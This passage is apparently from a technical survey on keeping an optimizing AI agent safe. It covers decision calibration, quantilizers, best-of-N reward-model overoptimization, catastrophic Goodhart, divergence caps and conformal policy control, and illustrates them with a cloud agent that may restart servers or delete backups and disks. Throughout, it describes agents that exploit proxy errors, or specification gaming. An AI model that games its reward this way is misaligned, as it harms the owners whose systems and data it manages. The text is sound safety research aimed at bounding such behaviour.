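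The harm-score example shows this. Suppose the owner's limit on predicted harm is 1.5% and every pool contains all kinds of action. The agent prefers unusual actions for their estimated savings, followed by restarts, which make up 5% of the routine actions and cause harm 1.8% of the time. The other routine actions cause harm 0.01% of the time, so the routine average is still 0.1%. The builder corrects the score of each kind of action as the agent reaches it:

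| Round | Actions the agent takes | Predicted harm | Observed harm | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unusual | 1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | Restarts | 1% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 3 | Other routine actions | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 4 | Other routine actions | 0.01% | 0.01% | No change |

A builder who stopped after the first round would have removed the worst error, but the agent would still cause harm almost twice as often as predicted.

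The procedure ends because every correction makes the predictor more accurate. If a share q of cases has an average error d, adding d to their predictions lowers the mean squared error by q·d². In round 1, this is 0.1 × 0.081², or about 0.00066. Zhao and colleagues show that, with K actions, each round that doesn't end the procedure lowers the squared error by at least ε²/K. The squared error can't fall below zero, so the number of rounds is at most on the order of K/ε². For K = 4 and ε = 5%, that is about 1,600, but the algorithm needed only about five rounds in their main experiment.

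### Accurate forecasts of the agent's own results

With a decision-calibrated predictor, the agent can forecast its average loss before it knows any outcomes, using only unlabelled cases from the same source. Its expected disappointment is therefore zero.

Decision calibration in the original sense also implies that the agent could not do better by adopting the rule of an agent with a different loss from the same family. Let δ be the agent's own rule and δ′ the other one. Then

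actual loss of δ = forecast loss of δ ≤ forecast loss of δ′ = actual loss of δ′.

The inequality holds because δ minimizes the forecast loss in every case, and both equalities come from decision calibration.

*Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2024) states a related result for a single rule. In the cases where the agent takes action k, it can also forecast the average loss any other action would have brought. If the forecast loss is lower for halving a server than for keeping it, then halving was better on average across all the months in which the agent halves a server.

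Zhao and colleagues tested their algorithm on images of skin lesions in seven diagnostic categories, using a classifier that was about 90% accurate. In an example with two actions, treating or not treating, the actual loss was generally much greater than the forecast before the correction and almost matched it afterwards. They then tested 500 random loss functions with three actions each. The correction reduced both the average and the largest gap between forecast and actual loss more than Dirichlet calibration, an earlier method, did. The actual loss fell only slightly, so much of the gain was in reduced disappointment rather than better decisions.

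They also tried ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, with 40,000 images for the correction and 10,000 for testing. The correction still helped with 1,000 categories, but less than with ten, and it needed more rounds and overfitted more easily.

### When trusting the predictions is the safest rule

An owner may know that a predictor passes the per-action tests but nothing else about its errors. Many true outcome rates are consistent with that knowledge. Should the agent still act as if every prediction were correct? In October 2025, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, proved that it should, if the aim is the best average utility in the worst consistent case. The argument comes down to this:

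1. An agent that takes the predictions at face value gets exactly the average utility it forecasts in every consistent case, because the predictions are right on average for each action and utility is linear in the outcome rates.
2. In one consistent case, every prediction is exactly right. No rule based on the predictions can beat the face-value rule there, so no such rule can guarantee more.

Weaker calibration calls for more caution. If the owner knows only that the predictions are right on average over all cases, the safest rule ignores individual predictions and always takes the best action for the overall average. If the predictions are right on average within certain ranges of predicted values, the agent should act on the average for the range each prediction falls in. But once the predictor passes one test per action, further tests don't change the safest rule. Several agents can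 also use the same predictor if it passes the tests for all of them.

The result concerns the worst case, so another rule may do better in the actual case. In the earlier example, the servers with a predicted 2% chance of high load were riskier than those with 8%. An owner who knew this might reverse the agent's choices, but the per-action tests don't reveal it. The theorem also assumes exact calibration, finitely many actions and an owner who cares only about average utility, so it doesn't apply to an owner with a firm limit on outages.

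Kiyani and colleagues' experiments test a weaker condition, under which a predictor's errors are uncorrelated with its predictions. Networks trained in the usual way on squared error approximately satisfy it. On a bike-sharing task with three staffing levels, the face-value rule had an average utility of 0.474 on ordinary test data, compared with 0.463 for the cautious rule. When the researchers changed the outcomes to lower the face-value rule's utility as much as the condition allowed, the face-value rule averaged 0.393 and the cautious rule 0.412. An investment task with house prices gave the same pattern. The experiments therefore show how caution lowers or raises utility without decision calibration, but they don't test the main theorem.

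### Predictions made one round at a time

The methods so far use a fixed dataset and assume that new cases come from the same source. Noarov and colleagues drop this assumption. In their setting, the predictor issues a prediction, learns the outcome and continues to the next round, and even an adversary who has seen the whole history may choose the outcomes. The builder names a list of conditions in advance, such as "the agent restarts a machine" or "the agent restarts a machine on a weekend". In each round, the algorithm

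1. tallies the past errors under each condition, counting overestimates and underestimates separately;
2. gives more weight to conditions with a large accumulated error;
3. draws a prediction from a distribution chosen so that the expected weighted error will be close to zero or negative, whatever the outcome.

With d predicted quantities, M conditions and T rounds, a condition that holds in n rounds has an expected average error of at most the order of

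√(ln(2dMT)/n),

plus a smaller term. If the conditions are the agent's own actions, the agent has almost no swap regret, meaning that it could not have done much better by replacing every use of one action with some other action.

The guarantee is strong because it needs no assumption about where the outcomes come from, but it is too loose for rare harm. A predictor of 1% risks needs a bound of at most half a percentage point. The theorem doesn't specify the constant in its bound, but if the constant is 1, with one predicted quantity and ten conditions, a condition would have to hold in more than 600,000 rounds before the bound became that small.

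### Prediction sets for each action

An owner who wants to avoid bad outcomes with high probability needs more than correct averages. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, published in June 2026, adapt conformal prediction to this aim. Their agent computes a prediction set C(x) of possible outcomes and takes the action whose worst utility over that set is highest. The sets must satisfy

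P(Y in C(X) | the agent takes action a) ≥ 1 − α for every action a.

If the set contains the outcome, the utility is at least the worst value the agent allowed for. So for each action separately, the agent gets at least that utility with probability 1 − α.

Separate calibration for groups named in advance doesn't work here, because the sets determine the action and the action determines which cases the sets must cover. The method fits one threshold per action, all at the same time:

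1. Take a new case and provisionally give it one of the possible outcomes.
2. Add it to the calibration data and fit the thresholds by minimizing the pinball loss, which quantile regression also uses. Recompute the agent's actions as the thresholds change.
3. Keep the provisional outcome in the set if it passes the threshold for the action that the agent would take.
4. Repeat this for every other possible outcome.

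Under exchangeability, coverage for each action is at least 1 − α. If the cases are independent and there are no ties, coverage is at most 1 − α + K/((n + 1)·P(a)), where K is the number of actions and P(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a.

The main experiment used chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses (normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity) and α = 5%. The action-conditional method was compared with RAC, which uses the same kind of decision rule but guarantees only marginal coverage, and with an agent that maximizes expected utility after Noarov and colleagues' calibration. They chose the following actions:

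| Action | Expected utility after calibration | RAC (marginal coverage) | Action-conditional coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 44.5% | 30.9% | 4.9% |
| Antibiotics | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Quarantine | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Additional testing | 53.7% | 68.4% | 91.3% |

The action-conditional method made a seriously harmful choice in 0.35% of cases, compared with 3.99% for RAC. Both methods rule out very little: of the four possible diagnoses, the action-conditional method's sets contain 3.37 on average and RAC's contain 3.25. Zhu and colleagues cite these similar sizes to argue that the action-conditional method isn't much more conservative. When a set contains all four diagnoses, the agent orders additional testing, whose worst utility is 4, while no other action's worst utility exceeds 2. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from sending nearly everyone for tests. The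 utilities came from earlier work, in which ChatGPT generated them.

In a stress test that made one action progressively rarer in the calibration data, coverage for that action also fell below the 95% target, to about 93%, compared with 87% for RAC. Part of the reason may be that the guarantee assumes the fitting step finds the exact minimum, while the experiment allowed at most 300 gradient steps. The upper limit on coverage is also uninformative for rare actions. With about 2,100 calibration images, the limit for quarantine is 7 percentage points above the target, which is more than 100%.

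In a second experiment, an agent decided whether to recommend a film to a user without knowing the user's rating of it. The action-conditional method met the coverage target for both actions and had a worst-case utility comparable to RAC's. This problem is easier than most that agents face because it has only two actions.

### Outcomes that depend on the action

In the X-ray experiment, the agent's action doesn't change the diagnosis. Most of the theory assumes this, and also assumes that the loss for each combination of outcome and action is known. The theory suits an agent that predicts server load, since halving a server's capacity doesn't usually change how many customers want to use it. But the builder can observe whether deleting a disk causes an outage only if someone deletes the disk.

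The theory applies again in principle if the builder treats the outcome as a list of what each action would have done. But each record contains only one entry from that list, the result of the action actually taken. If the records come from people who chose at random from pools of 30 candidates, their choice matches the agent's in about one record in 30, so 30,000 records yield about 1,000 usable outcomes. When a correction changes the agent's choices, the builder needs records that match the new choices.

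The agent could collect the missing outcomes by acting, but measuring the harm rate on 400 unusual actions this way would cause about 36 incidents. A sandbox can replace these trials only if it reproduces what makes the actions dangerous.

Learning only from the agent's own actions also leaves some errors uncorrected. If the predictor assigns safe restarts a 3% probability of harm, an agent with a 1.5% limit never performs them, so the averages include no restarts. The predictor still passes every test on the actions taken, but the owner loses the savings from restarting.

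### Contexts, rules and data

The guarantee holds only on average across the contexts in which the agent takes an action, so restarts might cause harm 1% of the time overall but 8% of the time on database servers. Adding "restarts a database server" to the list of conditions corrects this error, but a longer list needs more data, and pointwise coverage is still unattainable for the reasons given earlier. Individual decisions can also remain ambiguous because, as Du and colleagues point out, two decision-calibrated models can recommend different actions for the same case. Their algorithm therefore reconciles the two models' predictions as well as calibrating them.

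The guarantee covers only the decision rules that the builder included, just as conformal sets built for named shifts cover only those shifts. It can therefore fail when the agent chooses from a larger pool of actions. If forecast errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of $300, a forecast corrected for a pool of ten equally good actions is $290 too high for a pool of 100. The calibration can also fail if the harm limit changes or a different language model proposes the actions.

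Calibration requires more data as the number of actions grows. In Zhao and colleagues' bound for all losses with K actions, the sampling error is proportional to K^(3/2)/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of cases. Doubling K therefore requires eight times as many cases. Calibrating to a single known decision rule requires far fewer. Estimating a 1% harm rate with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 400 cases per action, or 40,000 cases for 100 equally common actions. If the agent takes an action only once in 1,000 cases, collecting 400 examples of it would take about 400,000 cases.

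An agent built on a large language model may never take exactly the same action twice, so its builder has to group similar actions together. If a group contains both safe and dangerous actions, the agent can again favour the dangerous ones while the predictor looks calibrated.

When a predictor is not calibrated to the agent's decision rule, its forecasts don't match the results of the actions the agent chooses, though they may still match the results of ordinary actions. Totals over the chosen actions can also hide the problem. If the predictor forecasts seven incidents from shutdowns and one from disk deletions, but shutdowns cause one and disk deletions cause seven, the predicted total of eight is correct even though disk deletions are seven times as risky as predicted.

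## Limiting how far the agent may search

Calibrating a predictor to one decision rule stops working when the agent searches harder. A builder can instead accept that the predictor has errors and limit how far the agent departs from a reference policy whose risk is known. This limit holds wherever the errors are.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such an agent and called it a quantilizer. According to MIRI's summary of her work, *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by estimated value and picks one at random from the top share q, whereas a maximizer picks the highest-ranked action. With q = 1%, it imitates the reference policy but chooses only from the 1% of that policy's behavior with the highest estimated value.

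Deriving the bound on harm takes two steps. Let P(a) be the probability that the reference policy takes action a, and h(a) the true probability that a causes harm.

1. The quantilizer takes an action in the top share q with probability P(a)/q and any other action with probability zero. Its likelihood ratio is therefore at most 1/q, which is the cap β.
2. Its harm rate is the sum of its action probabilities times h(a), so it is at most 1/q times the sum of P(a)·h(a), which is the reference policy's harm rate.

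If the reference policy causes harm once in 100,000 actions, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes harm at most once in 1,000 actions. It reaches that rate only if all the harmful actions are in the top 1% of estimates. The bound doesn't depend on the estimates, so it holds even if the predictor rates harmful actions highest.

For the cloud agent with an average saving of $500, τ = $400 and σ = $300, the choice of q has these effects:

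| Share q | Average estimate | Average true saving | Highest possible harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (reference policy) | $500 | $500 | 0.001% |
| 10% | $1,378 | $1,062 | 0.01% |
| 1% | $1,833 | $1,353 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | $2,184 | $1,577 | 1% |
| 0.01% | $2,479 | $1,767 | 10% |

Each row multiplies the possible harm by ten, but the extra saving shrinks from $562 to $190.

Under the cap, a rule can take each action at most 1/q times as often as the reference policy does. It therefore gets the highest possible average estimate by taking the actions with the highest estimates as often as the cap allows.

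In practice the agent can draw 10,000 candidates from the reference policy and pick at random among the best 100. The likelihood ratio is then at most 10,000/100 = 100. Taking the single best of 100 candidates also caps the ratio at 100 but saves slightly less, $1,302 on average.

### Sequences of actions and unmeasured benefits

MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires three steps: switching off alerts, deleting the backups and deleting the main disk. The reference policy takes all three once in a billion sequences. If the agent quantilizes each step separately with q = 1%, it can be up to 100 times as likely as the reference policy to take each step, and so up to 100³, or one million, times as likely to take all three. The disaster can then happen once in 1,000 sequences. Quantilizing whole three-step plans limits the increase to a factor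 of 100, but the agent then has to draw and score complete plans.

The bound also assumes that the predictor leaves out only harms. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens if it leaves out benefits too. Suppose 99% of the reference policy's actions have an unmeasured benefit of $50 and the other 1% have an unmeasured loss of $4,950. If that 1% have the highest estimates, a quantilizer with q = 1% takes the unmeasured loss of $4,950 every time, although the reference policy's unmeasured effects average zero. Carey proves that if unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation of the reference policy has a guarantee.

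Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, using human play as the reference policy. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel. The quantilizers beat reinforcement learning on the true score in all three tasks. They clearly beat imitation only on the hopping robot, with q = 1%, and did somewhat worse on the other two. These quantilizers were networks trained on a limited number of recorded games, so they only approximated the rule that the theorem covers.

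### Best-of-N sampling and reward models

In best-of-N sampling, a common way to search with a language model, the model generates N responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The reward model is a surrogate, usually trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. As with any choice among N independent candidates, the likelihood ratio is at most N.

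Researchers usually measure how far such a search goes by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio over the new policy's responses. For best-of-N, the conventional formula is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 3.6 for N = 100.

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of the human judges, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and optimized against the proxies. This let them compare the proxy's score with the gold score at every stage. The gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off and fell. For reinforcement learning, with d for that square root, the gain in gold score followed

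gain = d(a − b ln d),

where a and b depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at ln d = a/b − 1. By this formula, the entire gain is gone once the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Reinforcement learning used more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same stage, but the relation between proxy and gold scores was similar.

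*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (September 2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer and larger models and studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested values of N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts.

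The peak gain in gold score grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation. Growth in proportion to ln M explained almost as much (99.0%), while growth in proportion to M explained 57.1%. The pattern persisted when added noise changed a third of the labels.

Their theory gives a ceiling on the gain for normally distributed rewards:

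gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward among ordinary responses, and p is the share of responses in the data relevant to a given prompt. The KL part follows from the same argument as the earlier bound σ√(2 ln N). If p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the data part of the ceiling by only 37%. Once the KL divergence exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), further search cannot raise the ceiling.

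The theory doesn't explain why the true reward falls after the peak, because its ideal proxy is a posterior mean, and with such a proxy a larger KL limit never lowers the average true reward. A real proxy has errors that the search can exploit. The gold model is also a model that stands in for human preferences, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with actual human preferences to future work.

### When best-of-N is optimal and when it degrades

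Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed the regret of best-of-N for a reward model with mean squared error ε² on ordinary responses. Because the likelihood ratio can reach N, the mean squared error on chosen responses can reach Nε², just as an ordinary error rate α can grow to Nα. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that

regret ≤ R·C/N + √N·ε,

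where R is the range of the reward. C measures coverage, meaning how readily the reference policy produces good responses. It is the average likelihood ratio of a good comparison policy over that policy's own responses. If 5% of ordinary responses are correct and the comparison policy picks among those at random, C = 20.

The first term falls with N because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good response, but the second rises because the pool is also more likely to contain an overrated one. With R = 1, C = 20 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are equal at N ≈ 160, where the bound is 0.25. At N = 10,000 the bound is about 1, the full range of the reward. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the actual regret grows as √N·ε.

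Best-of-N is nearly optimal if the comparison policy's largest likelihood ratio is also small, as in the example, where the ratio is 20 for every correct response. The first term then shrinks as exp(−N/20), and N ≈ 92 lowers the bound to 0.11. In general, no method can guarantee a regret below the order of √C·ε, which is 0.045 here. If the comparison policy relies on a few very rare responses, its largest ratio can be far above the average, and best-of-N can miss the optimum for every N.

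The difficulty is that N controls two things at once, the amount of computation and the strength of the optimization. Huang and colleagues separate them in a method called inference-time pessimism. It gives each response the likelihood ratio

max{0, (V − λ)/κ},

where the builder chooses κ and the method sets λ so that the ratios average 1 over the reference policy. This is the best policy under a penalty on the χ² divergence, a measure based on the average squared deviation of the likelihood ratio from 1. The procedure is:

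1. Draw N responses, score them and compute λ from the scores.
2. Go through a set of N draws and accept each with a probability proportional to its ratio.
3. Return the first accepted response, or one more ordinary draw if none is accepted.

Suppose 90% of a cloud agent's candidates have an estimate of $200, 9% have $600 and 1% have $1,000. With κ = $10, λ is $540 and the three ratios are 0, 6 and 46. The agent therefore takes a $1,000 candidate 46% of the time, no matter how many candidates it draws. Best-of-1,000 almost always takes one, which is a disaster if all the $1,000 estimates are mistakes.

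For a suitable κ, the method's regret is of order √C·ε, which is the best possible, and the bound doesn't grow with N. But the right κ depends on C and ε, which the builder may not know. Performance can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level.

In the experiments, Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, answered school mathematics problems (GSM8K), science and mathematics questions (MMLU) and harder mathematics problems (MATH). With N = 8,192, accuracy changed by these percentages relative to the model's ordinary answers:

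| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MMLU, best-of-N | MMLU, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

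Pessimism did better than best-of-N in eight of the twelve comparisons, most clearly with the weakest reward model on GSM8K. Many of the differences are not statistically significant, and the comparison favours pessimism because the researchers used the best κ but did not tune N. They suspect the gap is small because answers in these tasks are either right or wrong, and in such cases a well-chosen N is already near-optimal.

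### Light and heavy tails

Whether more search raises the true value of the chosen action depends largely on the tail of the error distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses an agent that accepts only actions with estimates above a bar, and raises that bar without limit. The paper assumes that errors are independent of true values, and that true values have a finite average and no upper limit.

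- If the errors have sufficiently light tails, the average true value of the accepted actions grows without limit.
- If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values have much lighter tails, the average true value falls back to that of an ordinary action. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure.

An extremely high estimate can come from a high true value, a large error, or both. If errors are normally distributed, large ones are so rare that the most likely explanation is a combination of the two. If errors have heavy tails, a huge error is far more likely than a true value that high, so the estimate gives almost no information about the action's true value.

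The next table shows this for the cloud agent, with normally distributed true values (τ = $400) and two kinds of error, each with a standard deviation of $300. All amounts are relative to the average action.

| Minimum estimate | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, Student's t errors, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $490 | $530 |
| $1,000 | $760 | $680 |
| $1,500 | $1,050 | $500 |
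| $2,000 | $1,350 | $300 |
| $3,000 | $1,970 | $170 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the best bar in the table is $1,000, which about one candidate in 50 passes. An owner who tested only the first two bars would conclude that stricter selection helps.

Selecting actions with high estimates can fail even when errors have light tails, if the errors depend on true values. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The predictor is exactly right about values outside −1 to 1 and has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 inside that range. The errors average zero for every true value, but very high estimates come almost entirely from mediocre actions, so the average true value of the accepted actions falls to zero.

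Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's rewards were approximately normal on text from a language model. Its tail was ambiguous on random text, but the smaller model's rewards looked normal there. Light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are also light-tailed. If they are, heavy-tailed errors can't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, and Kwa and colleagues suspect the cause is dependence between errors and true values.

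A builder can remove the heavy tail by clipping the estimates to a fixed range. Clipping is harmless only if the true values have no important extremes. As Kwa and colleagues note, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

### Average divergence and the largest ratio

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually penalize KL divergence from the original model. A cap β on the likelihood ratio keeps the KL divergence at most ln β, but a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small ratio. The divergence averages the log of the ratio over the new policy's actions, so rare actions barely affect it even if their ratios are large.

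Suppose that the reference policy deletes all backups once in a billion actions, and the new policy does so once in 1,000 but otherwise behaves the same way. The likelihood ratio for this action is one million, but the action adds only 0.001 × ln(1,000,000) = 0.014 to the KL divergence. The total is 0.013 because the new policy takes every other action slightly less often. Choosing the better of two candidates sampled from the reference policy gives a KL divergence of 0.19, about 15 times as much, but can't make any action more than twice as likely.

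To compare the limits, take a reference policy that causes harm once in 100,000 actions, and set each limit at the level that a quantilizer with q = 1% reaches. The worst policy within each limit has the following harm rate:

| Limit | Worst possible harm rate |
|---|---|
| KL divergence at most ln 100 = 4.6 | 46% |
| Average likelihood ratio, over the new policy's actions, at most 100 (a χ² limit) | 3.1% |
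| Every likelihood ratio at most 100 | 0.1% |

The agent's search will find the worst policy only if the harmful actions also have high enough estimates. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the estimates are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average estimate and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the agent mistakenly values deleting the backups at $1 million, doing so once in 1,000 actions raises the average estimate by about $1,000, with a KL divergence of 0.013. If the estimates were normally distributed with a standard deviation of $500, no policy with that KL divergence could raise the average by more than about $80.

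They also searched for a text that would exploit the larger reward model in this way. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The text was so improbable under the original model that the penalty would easily have deterred its use. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

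The penalty's form also affects how strongly the policy favours high estimates. Under a KL penalty with weight κ, the best policy multiplies an action's probability by a factor proportional to exp(V/κ). If estimates range from $0 to $1,000 and κ = $100, the policy can favour the highest over the lowest by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A χ² penalty with the same weight keeps every likelihood ratio at 11 or below. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy's score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score.

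### What the limit costs

A cap also restricts good actions. If the reference policy proposes an excellent cost saving once in 100,000 actions, a quantilizer with q = 1% uses it at most once in 1,000, even if the predictor predicts its value correctly every time. The quantilizer can never choose an action that the reference policy never takes. In the cloud example with normal errors, taking the best of 10,000 candidates would save $1,733 on average, about $380 more per action than a quantilizer with q = 1%. With heavy-tailed errors, the cap may leave the average saving unchanged or even raise it.

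The owner also has to know the reference policy's harm rate. Confirming a rate no higher than one in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 recorded actions without an incident, and the records must cover a long enough period to include delayed harm. A later section explains how to set the cap from calibration data.

A cap on search can't make the agent safer than the reference policy in the worst case. Suppose an owner can accept losing all customer data at most once in ten million actions. A reference policy that loses the data once in 100,000 actions is already 100 times too dangerous, and a quantilizer with q = 1% could be 10,000 times too dangerous. The builder must first remove such actions from the reference policy, for example by denying the agent permission to delete backups.

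## Conformal guarantees for actions the agent selects

To set the cap from data, a builder needs the harm rate of a policy that hasn't been run yet, but only has records from the reference policy. Conformal methods can still work with these records if the agent's choices are the only thing that changes. Nobody knows in advance how a server will respond to an action, but the builder can often calculate how much more often the new policy will take that action than the reference policy does.

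### Weighting the calibration cases

Split conformal prediction counts every calibration case equally. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, instead weight each case by its likelihood ratio w. Like the methods for shifts named in advance, theirs assumes that only the mix of inputs changes, which is called covariate shift. For a new action, the procedure is:

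1. Compute w for each of the n calibration cases and for the new action.
2. Divide each ratio by the sum of all n + 1 ratios, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Sort the calibration cases by error and add up their weights, starting with the smallest error, until the total reaches 1 − α. The error at that point is the bound q̂.
4. If the total never gets there, because the new action itself holds more than α of the weight, q̂ is infinite.

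This works because each weight is the probability that its case is the new one, given all n + 1 cases but no record of which is new. Without a shift, these probabilities are equal. Suppose instead that the agent takes one action three times as often as the reference policy does, and another equally often. A case with the first action is then three times as likely to be the new one as a case with the second. A constant factor in w cancels in step 2, so the builder needs to know the ratio only up to such a factor. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, similar weights handle label shift, in which the mix of outcomes changes instead.

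Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, with a target coverage of 90%. Over 5,000 random splits, unweighted intervals covered 90.2% of unshifted test cases but only 82.2% of artificially shifted ones. Weighting raised coverage of the shifted cases to 90.8%. It also made coverage vary more from split to split, because fewer cases effectively determined the bound. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common rule of thumb for how many cases do so.

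For an agent that takes the best of N candidates, w is the ratio N·F^(N−1) derived earlier. With 500 calibration cases and α = 10%, the results are roughly:

| Pool size N | Effective sample size | Chosen actions with no finite bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0% |
| 10 | 95 | 0% |
| 100 | 10 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 94% |

The infinite bounds are a useful warning that the records contain too few actions like the chosen one. An unweighted bound would look equally precise for every pool size.

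### When the calibration data also train the model

The weights above require a selection rule that doesn't depend on the calibration data. A builder with only 100 measured actions may want to train on all of them and still get a bound. The model's errors on those actions then influence which new action the search finds, so the new action depends on the measured ones. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (2022).

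Their solution asks, for each old case, how likely the design process would have been to propose it if it had been the new one:

1. Provisionally give the new design an outcome y.
2. Remove old case i from the data, put the new design with outcome y in its place, and refit the model.
3. Calculate how likely the search would be to propose case i under the refitted model, relative to its probability in the original data. This is the weight of case i, and its score is the refitted model's error on it.
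4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every old case. For the new design, use the model fitted to the original data.
5. Keep y in the prediction set if the new design's score is within the weighted quantile, then try the next value of y.

The sets contain the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α for any type of model, but the procedure requires a lot of computation. With 96 training cases and the 111 possible outcomes that Fannjiang and colleagues tried, it would require fitting the model 10,767 times. Ridge regression needs only 97 fits, because its predictions change linearly with y. With plenty of data, the builder can train on one part and calibrate on another, and the ordinary weights apply again.

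They first tested this on fluorescent proteins, using measurements of all 8,192 combinations of the thirteen differences between two known proteins. They trained a model on 96, 192 or 384 of these, then chose a new protein x with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness), so a larger λ favors high predictions more strongly. At λ = 6, one extra unit of predicted brightness makes a protein about 400 times as likely to be chosen.

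Coverage for blue fluorescence stayed close to the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%. But under the hardest search with 96 or 192 training cases, many intervals contained the whole range of brightness in the data. For red fluorescence, predicted brightness kept rising with λ, but beyond λ = 2 the intervals became less likely to lie entirely above the true brightness of one of the two original proteins.

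The second test used a neural network to design shell proteins for a virus that can deliver gene therapy. With 10,000 separate calibration cases, coverage was very close to 90% at every λ from 1 to 7. Almost all the sets were finite up to λ = 4, but at λ = 7 more than 17% were infinite.

### Why the guarantee lapses when it guides the choice

After one round of design, the builder may add the results to the data and design again. The cases then come from several policies, each shaped by earlier results. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends the weights to this situation. Computing the exact weight of a case requires summing the probability of the data over every order that puts that case last. With only 20 past cases and one new one, each weight requires a sum over about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, so in practice builders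 need an approximation.

These results all cover a policy that is fixed in advance, or one that depends on the data in a way the weights already account for. Fannjiang and colleagues recommend comparing the sets at several values of λ and choosing an acceptable trade-off. But *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that using the sets to select a policy introduces a further dependence on the data, which voids the guarantee.

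The optimizer's curse also arises when choosing among policies. Suppose ten policies each cause harm 6% of the time, the tolerance is 5%, and the builder estimates each rate from 200 cases. Each policy has about a 34% chance of appearing to meet the tolerance. If the estimates were independent, the chance that at least one did would be 98%. Estimates from the same calibration data are usually correlated, which lowers this chance but doesn't remove the bias.

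### Conformal Policy Control

Conformal Policy Control makes the choice of policy part of the calibration. It goes as follows:

1. Record actions taken by a reference policy whose average loss is at most α, along with their losses, which must lie between 0 and a known maximum B. For harm, the loss is 1 if it occurs and 0 otherwise, so B = 1.
2. Train a new policy by any method.
3. For each cap β, define a capped policy that takes each action with probability proportional to the smaller of its probability under the new policy and β times its probability under the reference policy.
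4. Starting with the smallest β, estimate the capped policy's loss from the weighted calibration cases. Include one imaginary new case with loss B and the largest weight a new action could have.
5. Raise β until the estimate exceeds α, then go back to the last value that passed. If none passes, use the reference policy.
6. In use, draw an action from the new policy and accept it with probability min{1, β × reference probability / new probability}. If it is rejected, draw again.

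Suppose the cloud agent has three kinds of action. Routine actions cause harm 0.1% of the time, unusual ones 2% and disk deletions 10%. The reference policy takes them 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, and the new policy 20%, 30% and 50%. The last column shows the estimate in step 4 for 1,000 calibration cases that happen to match the true rates exactly:

| Cap β | Routine | Unusual | Deletions | True harm rate | Estimate used in the search |
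|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
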